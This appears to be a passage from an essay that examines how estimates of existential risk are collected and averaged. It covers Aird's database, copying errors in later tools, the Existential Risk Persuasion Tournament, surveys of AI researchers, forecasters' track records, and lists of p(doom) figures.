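| Estimator | Estimate | Years | Yearly probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Martin Rees | 50% | 97 | 0.71% |
| Willard Wells | 0.35% | 1 | 0.35% |
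| 2008 survey | 19% | 92 | 0.23% |
| Fergus Simpson | 0.2% | 1 | 0.20% |
| Ord | 17% | 100 | 0.19% |
| Leslie | 30% | 500 | 0.07% |
| MacAskill | 1% | 80 | 0.01% |
| Metaculus | 1% | 80 | 0.01% |

The mean of the eight estimates is 0.22% and the median is 0.19%. Dickens left out the 2008 survey, which he had cited separately. Leaving it out and adding the 3% per century that the sheet attributes to Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours reproduces both of his numbers.

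The result depends on choices that have little to do with the evidence. One is whether to include Rees, an astronomer. He gave odds on the survival of "our present civilization", which is a good reason to leave his figure out of an estimate of extinction. Another is which average to use. A geometric mean, which multiplies the eight numbers together and takes the eighth root, gives very high values less influence than an arithmetic mean does.

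| Method | Yearly | Over a century |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of all eight | 0.22% | 20% |
| Median of all eight | 0.19% | 18% |
| Mean without Rees | 0.15% | 14% |
| Geometric mean of all eight | 0.11% | 11% |

Leaving out one person's estimate therefore lowers the mean by almost a third. Simpson's estimate comes from the doomsday argument, which infers how long humanity will last from the assumption that people alive now hold no special place in its history. Wells and Leslie also use this argument. Beard and colleagues rate such reasoning very low for rigour, though they think it can help people choose a starting point before they consider other evidence. The average omits Bostrom's 25% because he gave no time period, and the formula needs one.

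The conversion also spreads each risk evenly over time. Leslie's 30% over five centuries becomes about 7% for the first century. If he thought all the danger lay in that century, the yearly risk would be 0.36%, five times the value in the table.

Spreading the risk evenly across years is unrealistic over long periods. At a constant 0.2% a year, humanity would have a 1 in 500 million chance of lasting another 10,000 years. In the comments on the essay, Dickens said he found such tiny chances implausible for a species that had already survived for 200,000 years. Aird replied that this record is evidence about natural risks, and that human activity could have created a new, higher level of risk. He agreed that a high yearly risk must eventually fall or end in extinction. An average like Dickens's might describe the coming decades, but it is not a sound basis for projections over millennia.

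### Lost caveats and copying errors

Aird recorded Leslie's estimate as "at or above 30%", which kept some of Leslie's hedging. The calculation columns use 30% with no caveats and convert it to 0.07% a year.

Hedge drift happens when people repeat a claim and gradually drop its caveats. Writing as MichaelA in May 2021, Aird said that if he wrote his announcement again, he would probably mention hedge drift as a possible harm. He thought the database drew more attention to people's numbers than to their exact wording and the context.

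Metaforecast, a search tool that imported Aird's rows, stored a single probability for each. One stored version of its data has several errors, which later versions may have corrected. Garfinkel's range of 0.1–1% has a midpoint of 0.55%, but it is stored as 5.5%. Christiano's estimate of a 10% loss of expected value is stored as a 1% chance that something happens. The entrepreneur Jaan Tallinn's range of 33–50% is stored as 4,150% (41.5 instead of 0.415).

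Tallinn's number is obviously impossible, but Garfinkel's looks ordinary, and a reader would have to check the description beside it to find the mistake. Even a correct copy can involve a choice that readers don't see. In July 2019, the Metaculus forecasts of extinction by 2100 had a median of 1% and a mean of 8%. Metaforecast stored the mean, while the calculation columns use the median.

### Aird's proposed remedies

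Aird dealt with many of these problems in *Aggregating & inferring from x-risk estimates*, a set of slides for a short discussion of his work on nuclear risk estimates. He listed common mistakes, including combining estimates for different events or periods, giving weak sources equal weight, and using only arithmetic means.

He also listed ways a collection might do harm. The estimates may be noisy or biased, and readers may give this type of evidence too much weight. They may anchor on the numbers, or see more agreement or disagreement than there is, because some estimates are poor and others are not independent. Outsiders might think the compilers arrogant for putting numbers on what can't be known, or credulous for including estimates from cranks. A low estimate of nuclear risk might make people dangerously complacent.

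Aird proposed keeping the collection up to date and sorting the estimates into categories. He also suggested converting them to a few key quantities, using a transparent process with stated assumptions, but asked his audience whether this was sensible. He put question marks after two other suggestions, which were to weight the estimates and to show several averages and measures of spread. For the eight estimates above, a measure of spread would at least show that the highest yearly risk is almost 60 times the lowest, which the mean does not show.

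Weights are harder to get right. The unsigned copy of the spreadsheet has a column of weights, but its averages don't use it. The 2008 survey gets 10, Metaculus gets 3 and each of the others gets 1. Applying these weights changes the mean only from 0.22% to 0.20%, but it gives more than half of the total weight to the 2008 survey, an informal questionnaire with 13 respondents.

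## What later databases, surveys and tournaments show

In 2021 Aird tried several of his proposed remedies in his database of nuclear risk estimates. The estimates were stated in different terms, so he extrapolated from them to a few standard quantities, such as the yearly probability of any nuclear conflict. He used single numbers for this, but wondered in *Aggregating & inferring from x-risk estimates* whether to multiply whole probability distributions instead, which would keep track of how unsure each estimator was.

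Aird had also come to think that "nuclear war" was too broad an event for a single estimate. A war could involve one detonation or tens of thousands, and strikes on cities would send far more soot into the atmosphere than strikes on missile silos. In an unfinished draft, *9 mistakes to avoid when thinking about nuclear risk*, Aird (2021) recommended listing the important scenarios and then asking how likely and how bad each would be.

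Other people mostly took single numbers from this work. ERA Fellowship's introduction *Nuclear Risk* puts the chance of nuclear conflict at about 1% a year and credits a 2021 work by Aird, probably this database. In August 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how to improve forecasts, listed a median of 1.58% from Aird's work in a table with other estimates, including two rows from its own Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT).

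| Source | Event | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Aird, 2021 | "Contribution of nuclear risk to total existential risk" by 2100 | 1.58% |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | Extinction from all nuclear wars before 2100 | 1% |
| XPT nuclear experts, 2022 | Extinction from nuclear weapons by 2100 | 0.55% |
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe from nuclear war by 2120 | 0.1% |
| XPT superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction from nuclear weapons by 2100 | 0.074% |
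| Pamlin and Armstrong, 2015 | Collapse without recovery, or the end of all human life, by 2115 | 0.005% |

The top row is a median of other people's estimates, calculated after Aird had extrapolated from them, though it looks like his own opinion. Ord, Pamlin and Armstrong, and the 2008 survey are all in his first database, so the table counts them twice if he used them again in the second. FRI evidently read 1.58% as the probability of a catastrophe, but "contribution to total existential risk" could also mean a share of the total. A 1.58% share of Ord's 1 in 6 would be 0.26%. Although the database was designed to make estimates comparable, readers can misread this number when they see it outside the spreadsheet.

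### Asking everyone the same question

The XPT avoided the problem of mismatched events by putting the same questions to everybody. From June to October 2022, 169 people took part: 89 superforecasters, who had a record of accurate predictions about the near future, and 80 experts in various fields. (Another post by the Forecasting Research Institute swaps the two numbers, but 88 superforecasters answered one of the nuclear questions, so there can't have been only 80.)

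The questions were precise. For nuclear extinction, FRI asked for the probability that incidents involving nuclear weapons would kill everyone or leave fewer than 5,000 people alive by 2030, 2050 and 2100. Over four stages, participants made their own forecasts, argued about them in teams, wrote up their main arguments and could change their minds. FRI rewarded them for accuracy, and also for explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate. These are the final medians for 2100:

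| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction from AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Extinction from nuclear weapons | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| Nuclear weapons kill over 10% of humanity within five years | 4% | 8% |

The AI and nuclear rows give the medians of experts in those subjects. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that after four months of discussion, neither side had materially changed the other's views. They say this would be puzzling if the participants had been weighing the evidence methodically, but less so if people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, especially on questions so distant that they will never be confronted with the answer. Consistent with this, the strongest believers in AI risk gave extreme forecasts for the long run but not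 for the short run. They also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

Much of the wide disagreement in Aird's first database is probably real, and not just a result of people estimating different things. Even when experts and superforecasters all estimated the same event by the same deadline, the experts' median for extinction from AI was about eight times the superforecasters'.

A common question did help to locate the disagreement, though. The nuclear experts thought a catastrophe twice as likely as the superforecasters did, but extinction more than seven times as likely. Dividing each group's extinction median by its catastrophe median gives a rough chance that a catastrophe ends in extinction:

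superforecasters: 0.074 / 4 ≈ 2%

experts: 0.55 / 8 ≈ 7%

The two groups differed more about the aftermath than about the war. FRI suggests this reflects disagreement over nuclear winter, the cooling that soot from burning cities might cause. Some participants thought even a war between India and Pakistan could trigger one, while others doubted that a global war would.

They also disagreed about which past events to count when setting a starting estimate. Most counted no past nuclear catastrophes, because Hiroshima and Nagasaki fell far below the 10% threshold. Others counted hostile uses of nuclear weapons, which gives one or two in 77 years. One team noted that such choices could change an estimate by a factor of ten or more.

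FRI observes that the XPT's nuclear forecasts fell within the range of earlier ones. This is weak confirmation of the earlier estimates, because the participants may have anchored on them. The organisers had listed several below the question on nuclear catastrophe, including Ord's 0.1%, the 2008 survey's 1% and Pamlin and Armstrong's 0.005%.

An exchange in spring 2022, just before the tournament, shows how much more two parties can learn if they split a forecast into steps. Soon after Russia invaded Ukraine, Samotsvety, a team of skilled forecasters, estimated the risk that a nuclear strike would kill a Londoner in the following month. J. Peter Scoblic, a nuclear-policy specialist at the think-tank New America, then answered the same questions.

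| Step | Samotsvety | Scoblic |
|---|---|---|
| Russia and NATO exchange nuclear fire within a month | 0.067% | 0.10% |
| London is hit, given an exchange | 18% | 65% |
| An informed resident fails to escape in time | 25% | 70% |
| Share of people in central London who die | 78% | 78% |
| Product | 0.0024% | 0.036% |

Scoblic's estimate of the risk is about 15 times higher than Samotsvety's, but the two nearly agree on the first step and agree completely on the last. Almost all of the gap comes from the two middle steps, which depend on whether leaders can stop a nuclear war from escalating once it has begun. Strategists have argued about that since the early Cold War. Scoblic thought 18% was far too confident for such an open question, and he offered his own numbers with many caveats.

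The Forecasting Research Institute later tried something similar for AI, with 22 people chosen because they disagreed. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Four months of argument did not resolve the disagreement. The two groups also worked together to find the questions that would change their minds the most and will have answers by 2030, so events may still bring them closer.

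### Surveys of AI researchers

Surveys reach many more people than tournaments do, but give them less time to think. The largest is AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, a later edition of the 2017 survey in Aird's database. Most of its questions were the same as in earlier editions. Its 2,778 respondents were only about 15% of the researchers invited, so they may have been unusually interested in the subject.

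Each respondent saw only some of the questions about extinction. One version asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the 1,321 people who answered it gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. Another version asked about the same outcome, but only if it came from humans' inability to control advanced AI, and the median was 10%. This narrower outcome can't be more likely than the broader one, so the wording must have affected the answers, perhaps by bringing a particular scenario to mind. Depending on the version, between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents gave a chance of at least 10%, according to *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025).

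Wording had an even bigger effect on dates. The researchers gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. They gave the same odds for the full automation of every occupation only by 2116, although a machine that can do every task can presumably do every job. Answers also go out of date quickly. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that the 2022 edition had put the first of these dates at 2060, so the estimate moved 13 years earlier between two surveys held a year apart.

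The answers depend as much on who is answering as on what they read. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the organisers asked their audience a version of the 5% question, and the median answer was about 50%. The main reason for the higher figure is probably that people who go to a talk about AI risk tend to be worried about it, though the organisers had also added the word "unimpeded" and offered ranges instead of a blank space, and AI had advanced a good deal by then.

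The most recent survey results are not always probabilities. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November 2026 that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey wanted to slow or stop frontier AI development. This shows that concern is widespread, but it can't be recorded as a risk estimate, because one researcher might want a slowdown at a 2% risk and another only at 30%.

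The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) now runs a standing panel, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which puts repeated rounds of questions to experts, superforecasters and the public. FRI asked panellists what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI had followed a "rapid" scenario, and the average answer was 23%. The report at first presented this as an expert probability of 23% for the scenario itself. These quantities are different, because if every panellist were certain that exactly 23% of the panel would choose "rapid", they would all be certain that most would choose something else. FRI corrected the report after titotal and others objected, according to a comment on FRI's *Introducing LEAP*.

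### Whose estimates deserve more weight

If debate does not settle who is right, perhaps a track record can. By September 2025, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had answers. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the Forecasting Research Institute compared them with the forecasts. Both groups had underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. This is the probability each group had given to what actually happened:

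| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts did better than the superforecasters on AI but worse on climate technology, so their record is not a clear reason to trust their 3% for extinction from AI over the superforecasters' 0.38%. The experts expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The true figure was 0.01 million. Experts may tend to expect fast change in whatever they study, which would have helped their accuracy on AI but not on carbon capture. Across all the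 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and the individual forecasters did not beat a simple rule that nothing would change.

The results partly support averaging forecasts. The median of everyone's forecasts was more accurate than a typical individual's by roughly one standard deviation, but no more accurate than extending the current trend. On AI, both groups erred in the same direction, so averaging their forecasts could not remove the error.

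*AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) extends the check to October 2026. Benjamin Todd, whose own estimate of extinction risk is in Aird's database, scored several groups of forecasters against 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI the most. AI researchers had underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. Todd himself had expected AI to solve 32% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, which was more than most panellists expected. AI had solved 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

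Most of these misses come from one surprise, that AI improved faster from 2024 onwards, and someone who misjudged that would do badly on nearly every question Todd scored. Forecasters have done better on other checks. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%, though the same forecasters were 20 points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skills. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, written soon after ChatGPT came out, looked back at AI researchers' forecasts from 2016 and judged them "just right" overall. A group's reputation therefore depends a good deal on which questions are scored and when.

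Superforecasters have also changed their minds. In the spring of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives the superforecasters' median as 2028, two years earlier than the experts'. The public's answer was 2037. People who still discount superforecasters for being slow about AI may be judging them on views that many of them no longer hold.

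Even a perfect record of forecasting AI progress would be only indirect evidence about extinction. Like Ord's 10%, an estimate of extinction from AI has two parts: the chance that advanced AI arrives, and the chance of extinction if it does. Benchmarks mostly test the first part. Suppose a superforecaster with the median estimate of 0.38% had given advanced AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2100. That implies a 0.76% chance of extinction if it arrives. If recent progress convinced this forecaster that advanced AI was certain to arrive, the overall estimate would double to 0.76%, about a quarter of the experts' 3%. The rest of the gap concerns what advanced AI would do, which mathematics benchmarks don't measure. Fast progress could also raise the chance of extinction if advanced AI arrives, because it leaves less time for safety research, but how much is a matter of judgment.

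The passing of time without a disaster also provides almost no evidence about which forecasters are right. If one person gives a disaster a 1% chance in some period and another gives it 0.1%, and nothing happens, the evidence favours the second by a factor of only 0.999 / 0.99, or about 1.009. If the disaster is extinction and it does happen, nobody will be left to compare the forecasts. FRI found almost no correlation between accuracy on the XPT's short-range questions and estimates of any long-term risk, so the tournament's best short-range forecasters did not tend towards either high or low estimates.

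Before the tournament began, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to the subject because feedback is slow and good proxies for distant outcomes are hard to find. Better forecasters do not remove these problems. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI systems now equal or beat the best humans at ordinary forecasting questions, but says researchers still need to learn how far this carries over to other kinds of question.

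Weighting estimates by expertise is also hard. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), another survey, found that many AI experts who are highly skilled in machine learning have had little exposure to the main ideas of AI safety. They may know best how fast AI will improve but have thought little about how it might go wrong.

In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff tried to estimate the risk from past events instead of choosing between people's opinions. He collected classes of events that the arrival of superhuman AI might resemble, and used how often they ended badly as a starting point. For example, the spread of humans drove many large animals extinct, while no invention has yet wiped out humanity. Depending on how he combined and interpreted the classes, the chance of human extinction from AI by 2070 ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. That is about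 as wide as the range of opinions, but a reader can see why an estimate is high or low. Someone who thinks AI will affect humans as humans affected large animals should be near the top of the range, and someone who thinks AI is like earlier alarming inventions should be lower.

### Lists of p(doom)

Most people now encounter these estimates as p(doom), the informal name for a person's probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. Wikipedia and PauseAI, a group that campaigns to pause development of powerful AI, both keep public lists. These lists mainly give each person's name and a number or range, while Aird's database also describes the event being estimated and often includes notes on how he interpreted the source.

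The missing details matter most for the extreme values. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's 99% with Yann LeCun's estimate of effectively zero, without giving a time period for either. A 99% chance over all future time and a near-zero chance this century could both be right. News reports also leave out time periods. According to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind sees "at least a 10% chance" that AI could lead to human extinction. Aird would have entered this as "at or above 10%", as he did with Leslie's 30%, whereas a list that gives only "10%" presents a minimum as a best guess.

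Paul Christiano's p(doom) depends heavily on the definition. In April 2023 he published a post called *My views on "doom"*, because people kept asking him for the probability of a really bad outcome and the question has many versions. He gave a 22% chance of an AI takeover, a 20% chance that most humans die within ten years of the creation of powerful AI, and a 46% chance that humanity has irreversibly messed up its future within those ten years. Any of the three could fairly appear in a list with room for one number. None of them updates the 10% listed for Christiano in Aird's database, because that figure is a loss of expected value.
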